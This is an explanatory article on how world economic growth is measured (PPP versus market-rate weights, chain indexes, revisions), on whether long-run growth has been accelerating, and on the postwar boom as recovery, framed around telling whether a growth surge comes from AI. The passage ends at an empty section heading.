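# World economic growth rates and how to tell whether a surge comes from AI

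## What gross world product measures

Gross world product (GWP), also called world GDP, is the total value of the final goods and services the world produces in a year. From the 1990s to the 2010s, it grew by about three to four percent a year. Some forecasters expect advanced AI to push that rate far higher, and many define transformative AI by such a jump, so the growth rate has become a test of a technology's effects.

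A high growth rate does not by itself show that AI is the cause. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which compiles the most widely quoted world figures, reports in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026) that world output grew by 6.7 percent in 2021, about twice the 3.3 percent average of 2008 to 2017. No one credited AI for that growth, which came as businesses reopened after the pandemic had closed them and output had fallen by 2.7 percent in 2020.

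Any unusual rate therefore raises three questions: whether it lies outside normal variation, whether it is only recovery from an earlier fall, and whether AI caused it. Macao's economy, for example, grew by 75.3 percent in 2023, according to the IMF. That is well outside normal variation, but it was a partial recovery. The economy had shrunk by 54.4 percent in 2020 and by 19 percent in 2022, and compounding the yearly rates shows that output in 2023 was still about a fifth below its 2019 level. Guyana's growth of 63.3 percent in 2022 was not a recovery, because its economy had grown in each of the previous four years. It came from a new offshore oil industry. Such extremes average out in world figures, but the same questions apply. Before answering them, one has to deal with the fact that statisticians publish several different world growth rates for the same year.

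### Output, real growth and doubling time

The word "final" in the definition prevents double counting. The price of a loaf of bread already includes the flour the baker bought, so the flour is not counted separately. National statistics offices estimate their own countries' GDP, and international organizations combine these estimates into a world figure. The database behind the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) covers 197 economies, but some figures are missing, for example those for Syria after 2010.

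Real growth is the yearly percentage change in output after removing price changes. At market exchange rates, the dollar value of world output rose 14 percent, from $86.2 trillion in 2020 to $98.4 trillion in 2021, but real growth was only 6.5 percent. The rest came from inflation and from movements of other currencies against the dollar. Comparing dollar totals from one year to the next can therefore suggest a surge in output that didn't happen. The IMF publishes no inflation-adjusted dollar total for the world, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). It calculates world growth as a weighted average of national real growth rates.

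Growth per person also removes the effect of population growth. If output grows at rate *g* and population at rate *n*, output per person grows at (1 + *g*)/(1 + *n*) − 1, which is close to *g* − *n* when the rates are small. In the IMF's group of low-income developing countries, output grew by 4.8 percent in 2025, but output per person grew by only 2.5 percent. In the advanced economies, the figures were 1.9 and 1.6 percent. GWP can therefore rise quickly because more people are working, even if each produces no more than before.

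Writers on growth often convert percentage growth rates into doubling times, which are easier to picture over long spans. At a constant yearly rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is a fraction (0.03 for 3 percent).

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Output after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
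| 6% | 11.9 years | 1.8 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

The conversion holds only if the rate lasts. A single year of 6 percent growth, like 2021, doesn't show where output will be in twelve years. The last row corresponds to what forecasters call explosive growth, meaning GWP growth above 30 percent a year.

### Two ways to add up countries

Averaging national growth rates requires a weight for each country, which depends on how its output is converted into a common currency. Market-rate weights use the exchange rates at which people trade currencies. PPP weights use purchasing power parity, the rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods in both countries. *PPP Versus the Market* (Callen, 2007) gives the example of a hamburger that costs £2 in London and $4 in New York, which implies a PPP rate of two dollars to the pound, regardless of the market exchange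 rate. In practice, PPP rates are based on the International Comparison Program, a worldwide survey of prices for about a thousand products.

The two methods differ most for poorer countries. Machinery costs roughly the same everywhere because countries trade it, but a haircut in Lima is cheaper than one in New York because wages are lower. Market exchange rates therefore understate how much a poorer country produces. Callen put the ratio of market to PPP exchange rates at between 2 and 4 for most emerging and developing economies.

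Suppose the world has two countries. The rich one produces $75 trillion and grows at 2 percent. The poorer one produces $25 trillion at market exchange rates and grows at 6 percent. With market-rate weights of 75 and 25 percent, world growth is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 percent. If a dollar buys three times as much in the poorer country, that country's output at purchasing power parity (PPP) is $75 trillion. Each country then gets half the weight, and world growth is 4 percent, even though neither country's actual production nor its growth rate has changed.

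World growth can also rise without any country speeding up, which matters for spotting a surge. If both countries in the example keep growing at their old rates for ten years, the poorer one's share of world output at market exchange rates rises from 25 to 33 percent, and world growth rises from 3 to 3.3 percent.

Growth figures for 2025 show the same gap. The IMF put world growth at 3.5 percent, as the Associated Press reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), while the headline figure in the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) is 2.9 percent. The difference arises almost entirely because the IMF's headline figure uses PPP weights and the World Bank's uses market-rate weights. Each institution also gives the other version lower in its table, where the World Bank's PPP figure is 3.5 percent and the IMF's market-rate figure is 2.9 percent.

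Estimates of world growth in 2025 differ by about half a percentage point depending on whether economies are weighted by their output at purchasing power parity (PPP) or at market exchange rates. In the IMF's April 2026 table, advanced economies grew by 1.9 percent in 2025 and all others by 4.4 percent. Advanced economies produced 40.2 percent of world output in 2024 at PPP and 58.8 percent at market exchange rates, according to an October 2024 IMF note. Weighting by the PPP share gives world growth of 3.4 percent, the figure the IMF reported in April 2026 and later raised to 3.5 percent. Weighting by the market-rate share gives 2.9 percent.

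The gap between world growth measured at PPP and at market rates changes from year to year because it depends on how much faster poorer countries are growing. For 2006, Callen gives 5.1 percent at PPP and 3.8 percent at market rates. In 2021 the gap nearly closed, at 6.7 and 6.5 percent, because rich and poor economies rebounded together. A baseline from one series therefore can't be used to judge a number from the other. Someone who remembers the World Bank's 2.9 percent and then reads the IMF's 3.5 percent will see an acceleration of more than half a point that didn't happen.

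Each method suits different purposes. Callen recommends market rates for anything that involves financial flows and notes that economists generally prefer PPP for comparing well-being. PPP rates are also steadier, whereas currency swings can change a market-rate average of world growth even when every country grows at a constant pace. But PPP rates are harder to measure, and statisticians must estimate them for years between surveys and for countries the surveys miss.

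The choice of weights would matter a good deal for a surge that began in one country. According to the IMF, the United States produced 26.5 percent of world output in 2024 at market exchange rates and 15 percent at PPP. If AI raised American growth by five percentage points and had no effect elsewhere, world growth would rise by 1.3 points in the World Bank's headline series, which uses market-rate weights, and by about 0.75 points in the IMF's, which uses PPP weights.

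### How price indexes enter real growth

Within each country, statisticians divide spending on each kind of product by a price index, which tracks how that product's price has changed since a base year, to get a quantity. The harder step is adding up quantities of unlike products, which again requires prices. The older practice was to value every year's output at the prices of one fixed base year.

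Measuring growth at fixed prices is badly misleading when some prices collapse. Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, imagines an economy that makes only computers and oranges, whose consumers always spend half their income on each. Computer output grows by 10 percent a year and orange output stays flat. At fixed prices, measured growth starts at 5 percent, reaches 9.2 percent after 25 years and keeps climbing toward 10, because the growing number of computers is still valued at the old, high price. Yet output in each industry grows at the same rate as before, and consumers still spend half their income on oranges.

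The distortion was large in American data from the 1990s. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan 2000) recalculated US growth for 1998 with different base years and got 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices, and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. The last figure, which would look like explosive growth, arises because the calculation values every 1998 computer at what it would have cost in 1970, when such a machine would have been extremely expensive.

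The remedy is a chain index, which the US Commerce Department adopted in 1996. It compares each year only with the year before, then links the yearly rates together. For each pair of years, statisticians calculate growth once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's, multiply the two growth factors and take the square root. In the example of computers and oranges, this gives a steady rate of about 5 percent. If AI made some service extremely cheap, a chain index would weight the growth of that service by what people currently spend on it, while old prices would greatly overstate its contribution to growth. Only some countries chain their accounts, and the IMF keeps a list of those that do.

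Price indexes can also make real growth look too low, because quality improvements they miss appear as inflation. Measures of service output can have a similar effect. According to the World Bank's notes on its growth series, which Our World in Data reproduces in *GDP growth (annual %)* (2026), statisticians often have no good measure of what a service produces, especially in government, and infer its output from wages or the number of employees. An agency that used AI to handle twice as many cases with the same staff could then show no growth. Modest growth is therefore weaker evidence against an effect of AI than it looks, at least in the sectors where measurement is poorest.

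### How revisions change past growth

Published growth rates are often revised after the year is over. The largest well-documented revision to the world figures followed a new round of price comparisons, which the International Comparison Program released in December 2007. These estimates, for 2005, were the program's first to include China. The earlier figure for China was based on a comparison of Chinese and American prices from 1986. The new survey lowered the estimate of China's output at PPP by around 40 percent. The IMF then cut its estimate of world growth in 2007 from 5.2 to 4.7 percent, and lowered its estimates for every year from 2002 onward by about half a percentage point (Elekdag and Lall 2008, *Global Growth Estimates Trimmed After PPP Revisions*).

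The estimate of world growth in 2007 fell because the country weights changed. The revision lowered China's share of world output that year from 15.8 to 10.9 percent and India's from 6.4 to 4.6 percent, and raised the American share from 19.3 to 21.4 percent. Elekdag and Lall attribute nearly 27 percent of that year's world growth to China even after the revision, which implies that the Chinese economy was growing at between 11 and 12 percent. Shifting five percentage points of weight from China to the rest of the world, which was growing at about 4 percent, lowers the average by nearly 0.4 percentage points, so China alone accounts for most of the cut.

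According to the economist Ravallion, the 2011 round found markedly lower price levels in developing countries, which makes their output at PPP larger. The 2005 round had the opposite effect on China and India, and the one known change of method did not explain the 2011 finding. The round released in May 2024 moved 0.7 percentage points of world output from advanced to other economies, but the IMF's world growth rates for 2023 to 2025 stayed the same to the first decimal place.

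Almost every edition brings smaller revisions. In October 2025 the IMF put world growth in 2023 at 3.5 percent, according to figures reproduced in a brief by the Indian trade body GJEPC (2025). By April 2026 the IMF had lowered that estimate to 3.3 percent. Its figure for advanced economies was 1.7 percent both times, so the revision came from the other economies, and India's move to national accounts with a new base year probably contributed. The World Bank (2025) put PPP-weighted growth in 2023 at 3.4 percent and lowered it to 3.2 percent a year later.

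National statisticians also revise their estimates of economic output, sometimes by a lot. The IMF notes that Nigeria's estimate of its nominal output for 2019 rose by 40.8 percent when the country moved its base year to 2019 and began to count more of its digital and informal economy. Most of the added activity was not new. A researcher who compared a figure from the old series with the next year's figure from the new one would mistake the wider count for a boom.

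## World growth before 1950 and the dispute over acceleration

Official national accounts date from the twentieth century, so every world growth rate for an earlier period is a reconstruction. The reconstructions all show that output grew far more slowly before 1800 than it does now. They don't settle whether the growth rate has been rising for thousands of years or rose once, around the industrial revolution, and then leveled off. If it has been rising for thousands of years, a much higher rate would continue that pattern.

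### How Maddison and De Long built their figures

Most of the figures in use are based on the work of the economist Angus Maddison, who estimated population and output per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870, 1913 and many later ones. The long-run series at Our World in Data, which begins in the year 1, still draws on Maddison's work. For population data before 1500, Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a data review for the book *What We Owe the Future*.

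De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, went back much further by multiplying estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. The population figures came from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. De Long estimated incomes before 1820 from population growth rates, using a statistical relationship found in later data. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, output per person was about $1,165 higher for each additional percentage point of population growth. The reasoning is Malthusian. Where food limits population, a rise in income lets more children survive, so faster population growth is a sign of higher income.

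In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economist David Roodman rejects this method, objecting that De Long measured the relationship in a period when the world was escaping the Malthusian pattern and then applied it to a period when the pattern held. The method's estimates also poorly matched the figures Maddison later published for earlier dates. Maddison had income per person falling from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000, while De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494. De Long also added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods that price indexes miss, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over that period. Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of De Long's paper opens with his remark that his thinking on many of the issues had changed.

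Roodman therefore built a new series on Maddison's figures, in dollars of 1990 adjusted for purchasing power. The growth rates below follow from it.

| Period | Output, % a year | Population, % a year | Output per person, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
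| 1700 to 1820 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.11 | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.78 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Until 1820, almost all growth in world output came from population growth. Output would take about 1,600 years to double at the growth rate of the first millennium, but only 33 years at the rate between 1870 and 1913. Growth then slowed over the period of the two world wars and the Depression.

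### Which of the early figures rest on evidence

Some of the population figures are based on sources such as censuses in ancient China and Rome and studies of how many people a given kind of farming can feed. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their estimates, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Incomes are harder to estimate. France has good data from 1280 onward because documents such as the building records of Chartres Cathedral list wages and prices, but few places have similar records.

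The oldest income figures are assumptions. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, and gets world output of $1.6 billion. Between Maddison's dates before 1500, Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. That assumption gives the wrong direction of change for the Black Death. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague because fewer people shared the same land, but in Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

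Published estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but Roodman notes that they aren't independent, since authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades. The HYDE database, which climate modelers use, puts the uncertainty at 5 percent either way for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE.

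*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) is an informal study that compares several datasets, including recent archaeological ones. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a post on the historian's blog Book and Sword, goes further and argues that world GDP per person is the wrong measure for the ancient world and that nobody has the data to calculate it.

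Errors of this size can reverse the pattern. In the standard figures, population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.064 percent a year from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times the standard figure, which is well within HYDE's range, the two rates become 0.041 and 0.037 percent, and the acceleration disappears. The rise in growth after 1700 is much more certain. An error of up to 25 percent either way in output for 1700 would put growth from 1700 to 1820 between 0.33 and 0.76 percent a year, still far below the 2.1 percent of 1870 to 1913.

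### Why accelerating growth leads to infinity

The usual way to describe growth that speeds up with size is a single equation:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is output (or population), *s* is a constant that sets the pace, and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on *y*. If *B* is zero, *y*^*B* is always 1 and the growth rate is fixed at *s*, so growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, the growth rate rises with *y*, so growth is superexponential.

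Suppose *B* is 0.55. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68 percent as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 20 / (1 − 0.683), or about 63 years, so output would become infinite at a definite date.

Calculus gives the general result. The equation says that d*y*/d*t* = *s* × *y*^(1+*B*). Solving it from a starting value *y*₀ gives

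1/*y*^*B* = 1/*y*₀^*B* − *sBt*

The right-hand side falls linearly with time. When it reaches zero, *y* is infinite. Since *s* × *y*₀^*B* is the starting growth rate, this happens after 1 / (*B* × starting growth rate) years. If growth starts at 3 percent a year, that is about 61 years for *B* = 0.55 and 333 years for *B* = 0.1. Any *B* above zero makes *y* infinite at a finite date, though a smaller *B* makes that date later.

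Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued in *Science* in 1960 that exponential growth makes sense only if people have no effect on one another's chances. Two groups that each grow at 1 percent also grow at 1 percent when counted together, so size makes no difference to the rate. But people compete for resources and copy one another's inventions, and how much they do so depends on how many of them there are. They fitted an equation that allows for this interaction to 2,000 years of world population estimates, and it implied that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In the essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking.

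The forecast started to fail within a decade of publication. Roodman reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. People had fewer children as they became richer, which the equation did not account for.

### From population to ideas

Kremer's 1993 paper offered an economic reason for the acceleration. More people have more ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a tool or a field. Under Malthusian conditions, better technology feeds more people, who then have more ideas. Kremer extended the population data back a million years, fitted the equation to the figures up to 1960 and estimated *B* at 1.22, which means the growth rate rose slightly more than in proportion to population.

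The same feedback can work through output even after population growth slows, because a richer society can spend more on research. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the workers, machines and skills would double output by themselves, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Output becomes 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

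Standard growth models, such as Robert Solow's from the 1950s, which economists still teach, avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever happens to the economy. Roodman finds that if investment can raise technology as well as every other input, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy generally either explodes or decays. Explosion can happen even if new ideas become harder to find, as long as spending on research grows fast enough to compensate.

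### What Roodman's model finds

Roodman's paper, dated June 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026, adds chance to the equation. Output grows through reinvestment, shrinks through depreciation, and receives a random shock at every moment. The shocks affect later growth, so an early plague or invention can change the timing of everything that follows. Roodman chose the parameters that made the observed history most probable, calculating the probability of each data point from the one before it. The preferred version starts in 10,000 BCE, after the development of language, and uses one observation per decade from 1950 to 2010, plus one for 2019.

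The estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so zero is far outside the plausible range. In simulations that start from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of about 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make explosion possible without making it inevitable, but it made almost no difference. Randomness affected the timing of takeoff much more in simulations that began in 10,000 BCE. One exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still hadn't by 5000 CE.

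The forecast changes little under most changes to the data. Raising or lowering the older figures by the full HYDE uncertainty moves the median year only to 2043 or 2050. Starting a million years ago, or using every year after 1950, gives dates between 2041 and 2073. The uncertainty of the ancient data, the usual complaint about such forecasts, therefore has little effect here, although shifting all the early figures in the same direction wouldn't reveal an error in a single one.

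The recent data are a bigger problem. With Roodman's estimated values, the equation gives a growth rate of 0.6 percent for an economy the size of the world's in 1820 and 1.7 percent for 1950, both close to the reconstructed rates. For 2019 it gives about 7 percent, but actual growth was 2.9 percent. The explosion date also moves later as ordinary years go by. The median year was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019.

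Roodman reports that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90 percent of the paths his model simulated from earlier data, while every observation since 1990 was low compared with the simulated paths. If the model were right, its errors would be scattered at random. Their clustering suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break and that something has held growth back since.

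Roodman does not expect infinite output either. An infinity is a sign that the model no longer applies, because it omits something that matters when growth is very fast. The missing factor could be the time new inventions take to spread, which the equation assumes is zero, or it could be natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity uses up, output took off and then collapsed to nearly zero. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could grow explosively, collapse or do some of both. If the old pattern of acceleration resumes, Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause.

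### Separate growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson fits much the same history with a few periods of ordinary exponential growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses De Long's output series with different population figures for the earliest dates. Hanson's preferred version has three modes. The hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy will eventually double every 6.3 years. Farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labor. Industry has been taking over from farming slowly because each made the other more productive. Hanson estimated that industry would not become the larger part of the economy until 2020.

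This model fit the data better than smooth acceleration did, with an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best superexponential curve, which reached infinity in 2004. Hanson also tested the approach using data only up to 1900. A version with four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in Hanson's series, but the preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. The preferred version's formula also gives growth of between 5 and 6 percent a year in 2020, when the old and new modes are equally large, rising later to almost 12 percent. The world economy has shown no such rise, even allowing for De Long's adjustment for better goods.

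Hanson estimated that if another transition resembled the earlier ones, the economy would come to double every one to two and a half weeks, probably within the next century. This estimate extrapolates from only two transitions in economic history and a figure for the growth of animal brains, so the exact doubling time means little. The more useful idea is that growth rates can stay constant for a very long time and then change quickly, so a long steady period doesn't show that the next change is far away.

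### Was there any acceleration before the industrial revolution?

Garfinkel questions whether there is a long-run pattern to extrapolate. Everyone agrees that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel argues that there is almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend, and that a single transition fits the evidence at least as well. The most reliable premodern datasets are, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. Garfinkel also doubts the mechanism in Kremer's model, which probably overstates the role of new ideas in premodern growth.

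Garfinkel tests the strict hypothesis that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, meaning that *B* equals 1. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for *B* already contradicts this hypothesis but still leads to infinite output. Evidence against proportional acceleration therefore does not rule out a weaker acceleration.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended continuous acceleration in a reply to Garfinkel. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show much, but pointed out that discarding them also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against acceleration, since growth in that period was slower than the smooth curve implies. Growth clearly accelerated in the centuries after 1500, where the data are better. A model with several modes also has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano also doubted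 that the radiocarbon dates Garfinkel used can track ancient populations when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind.

The data after 1500 can't settle the dispute, because a single transition that took three centuries would produce the same pattern. The growth rate before 1500 would distinguish the two views, but nobody can measure it well. *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) calls the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems about right for the whole period since 10,000 BCE, but perhaps too favorable to acceleration for the part before 1500.

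### Steady growth in the leading economies

The best evidence against continuing acceleration comes from recent, well-measured data. Roodman reports that growth in US output per person has been remarkably steady since 1820, averaging 1.7 percent a year. Tom Davidson, building on Roodman's work in a report for Open Philanthropy, puts growth in output per person in the leading economies at about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

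World output rose about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019. Much of the rise in world growth after 1820 came from faster population growth and from more countries industrializing, rather than from technology improving at an ever faster rate. If a larger world economy did speed up technological progress in that way, growth should have risen first in the countries that use the best technology. Catch-up growth in industrializing countries can raise the world rate for a long time, but it ends when they reach the leaders. Given that limit and slower population growth, Roodman describes the conventional forecast as world growth of 2.5 percent a year or less by the end of this century.

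Before 1820 the leading economies were nearly stagnant. In France, which Roodman uses to represent them, output per person grew by about 0.05 percent a year between 1300 and 1820 and by 1.2 percent a year between 1820 and 1950. The change in growth looks more like a step than a smooth curve. De Long (2013) similarly argues in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* that the great rupture in economic life already happened, in the long nineteenth century.

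Roodman replies that nobody has a good explanation for the steadiness. The most natural explanation is that growth in ideas depends on population growth. But American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, and growth per person hardly changed. If there is no reason to expect steady growth to last, it could be a pause of a century or two within a longer acceleration. That is possible, but two centuries of good data deserve more weight than ten thousand years of mostly bad data, at least for forecasting the next few decades.

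### How surprising 10 or 30 percent growth would be

Growth figures before 1950 are averages over decades or centuries, so they can't show how unusual a single year of 10 percent growth would have been. They can only be used to judge how unusual sustained growth would be, and the competing readings of them lead to very different answers.

If growth in the leading economies stays as steady as it has been, sustained world growth of 10 percent a year would be extraordinary. With population growing at 1 percent, output per person would have to rise by about 9 percent a year, more than four times the usual rate in those economies. World growth of 30 percent would require output per person to rise by nearly 29 percent a year. Someone who expects steady growth to continue should first suspect that either rate reflects a recovery or a measurement problem, and should need strong evidence before accepting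 it as a new trend.

If growth is superexponential, such rates are due soon. In the model, the growth rate depends on the time left before the explosion date, reaching 10 percent about 18 years before it and 30 percent about 6 years before. Roodman's median explosion date is 2047, which puts those years at 2029 and 2041. By this model, today's growth of 3 to 4 percent looks strangely low. But the model has overestimated growth for decades, so the dates deserve much less weight than the general point that faster growth would have a precedent.

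If growth comes in separate modes, a rate of 10 percent would be surprising in any given year and would probably soon give way to much higher growth. In Hanson's illustration of a new mode, growth in the first noticeable year is only 6 percent above its old rate, which would turn 4 percent into about 4.2 percent. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Growth would pass through 10 and 30 percent quickly, so anyone waiting for those rates as a warning would have little time to act.

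If the industrial revolution was a single transition, as Garfinkel thinks likely, there is no historical trend that leads to 30 percent growth. That doesn't rule out a second transition, but the case for one would have to rest on the technology itself. The reconstructed growth rate rose about elevenfold between 1500–1700 and 1870–1913, slightly more than the tenfold rise from 3 to 30 percent. But that took nearly three centuries, measured between the midpoints of the two periods, while in forecasts of explosive growth the rise happens within a few decades.

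## The postwar boom, 1950 to 1973: recovery or a faster trend

Between 1950 and 1973, world output grew by nearly 5 percent a year in Maddison's figures, more than twice the rate of 1870 to 1913. This is the fastest sustained world growth on record, so later growth would have to be faster to be unprecedented.

The World Bank's yearly figures begin only in the 1960s. Worldometer, a statistics website that reproduces them, shows world growth peaking at 6.57 percent in 1964 and 6.40 percent in 1973. These rates weight countries' output at market exchange rates, while Maddison's use purchasing power parity (PPP). World growth exceeded 5 percent in nine of the twelve years from 1962 to 1973, but in only two of the next fifty, 1976 and 2021.

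Much of the boom came from population growth. From 1962 to 1973, output grew by 5.3 percent a year and population by 2.1 percent, so output per person grew by 3.1 percent. In 2023 population grew by only 0.9 percent. If output per person grew as fast now as it did then, world growth would be about 4 percent. World growth of 5 percent today would mean a larger rise in output per person than the same rate did in the 1960s.

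### Jánossy's argument

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued in the 1960s that the boom was a long recovery from the most destructive war in history. *The End of the Economic Miracle* (Jánossy, 1971) argues that every postwar "miracle" lasted only until output reached the level it would have reached without the war. That level is higher than prewar output, because people keep acquiring skills and technical knowledge even while factories stand idle.

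Tamás Vonyó describes the mechanism in *Socialist Industrialisation or Post-War Reconstruction?* (2010). In the long run, what an economy can produce depends on the number of workers and their skills. In the short run, it also depends on machines and workplaces. A war can leave a country with more skilled workers than it has suitable workplaces for. Each new machine then adds a lot to output because someone who can run it is already available. These high returns encourage heavy investment, and output grows fast. As the mismatch shrinks, each further machine adds less, until growth slows to the pace at which skills improve. In Jánossy's theory, more investment can't raise that long-run pace.

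Jánossy had seen planners mistake a recovery for a new trend. Hungary regained its prewar output in 1949 and kept growing rapidly, so the planners set ambitious targets for the 1950s. But growth slowed from 1952, as Kelly (2025) recounts in *The Statistical Underestimation of Structural Modernisation in Europe's Postwar Golden Age*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics.

Jánossy may have made a similar mistake when he took Hungary's growth between 1952 and 1964 as a new, faster trend that socialism had made possible. Vonyó uses Western estimates in place of inflated official figures and concludes that this growth was still part of the recovery, which lasted until about 1967.

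### Germany and Japan against their old trends

In Maddison's figures for Germany, which combine east and west, output per person grew by 1.6 percent a year between 1870 and 1913. As a simple test, the table extends that rate beyond 1913 and compares the result with actual output per person, in 1990 dollars.

| Year | Output per person | Pre-1914 trend | Output as a share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
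| 1938, before the war | $4,994 | $5,430 | 92% |
| 1946, the trough | $2,217 | $6,170 | 36% |
| 1950 | $3,881 | $6,580 | 59% |
| 1956, above the wartime peak | $6,177 | $7,240 | 85% |
| 1961, above the old trend | $7,952 | $7,840 | 101% |
| 1973 | $11,966 | $9,490 | 126% |

By this measure the recovery took fifteen years. Under the prior-peak rule, which counts only growth above the highest earlier output, the recovery would have ended in 1956, when output was still 15 percent below the old trend.

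German growth slowed roughly when Jánossy's theory predicts. Output per person grew by 6.7 percent a year from 1950 to 1961 and by 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1973. But 3.5 percent was still more than twice the pre-1914 rate, and by 1973 output was about a quarter above the pre-1914 trend. Unless that trend is the wrong baseline, something besides recovery was raising German growth.

Japan fits the theory less well. A country that is only returning to its old path should slow down when it gets there, but Japan did not. In Maddison's figures, its output per person fell from $2,874 in 1940 to $1,346 in 1945 and did not regain the 1940 level until 1956. In about 1964 it crossed the path implied by its growth of 2.7 percent a year between 1913 and 1940, and from then until 1973 it grew by about 8 percent a year.

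### What the war had damaged

West Germany was an exception to Jánossy's assumption that war-damaged economies were short of machines. German industry had 20 percent more fixed capital in 1945 than in 1936, according to a column on VoxEU, a website where economists summarize their research. Bombing had wrecked the railways and much of the housing in the cities, which left industry short of workers and millions of people in the countryside without jobs. The mismatch was real, but much of it was between where people lived and where the factories were.

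Germany's recovery also brought rapid growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain. Barry Eichengreen and Albrecht Ritschl, whose study Kelly summarizes, estimated that West German TFP grew by 15 to 20 percent a year between 1946 and 1950, compared with 2 percent in Britain. Most of the German growth came from restoring supplies of coal and other inputs to existing factories. So although economists often treat TFP growth as a sign of better technology, a jump in TFP after a severe disruption is poor evidence of a new technology.

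Damaged economies also do not always return to their old path. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) studied two centuries of wars for its *Transition Report 2022-23*. In 29 percent of cases, output per person returned within five years to the trend of comparable countries that had not been at war. In almost half, it was still below that trend after 25 years. *Recovery from economic disasters* (Ćorić and Škrabić Perić, 2024) examined 180 economic disasters in 38 countries and 204 more recent ones in a wider group of countries, and found large and very persistent losses.

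The old trend is only an estimate of where a recovery will end, and a poor one if the war has also reduced what the country could produce at full capacity. Eastern Europe after 1945 illustrates the problem. The populations of Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union fell by 10 to 20 percent from 1939 to 1950, according to VoxEU, and the region lost many of its skilled workers and managers. Jánossy's mechanism works only if those people survive and stay. Vonyó (2017), in *War and socialism*, compares 24 European countries and attributes the east's slower growth in the 1950s and 1960s mainly to low investment and a weak recovery, and less to inefficient planning.

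### Fast growth without war damage

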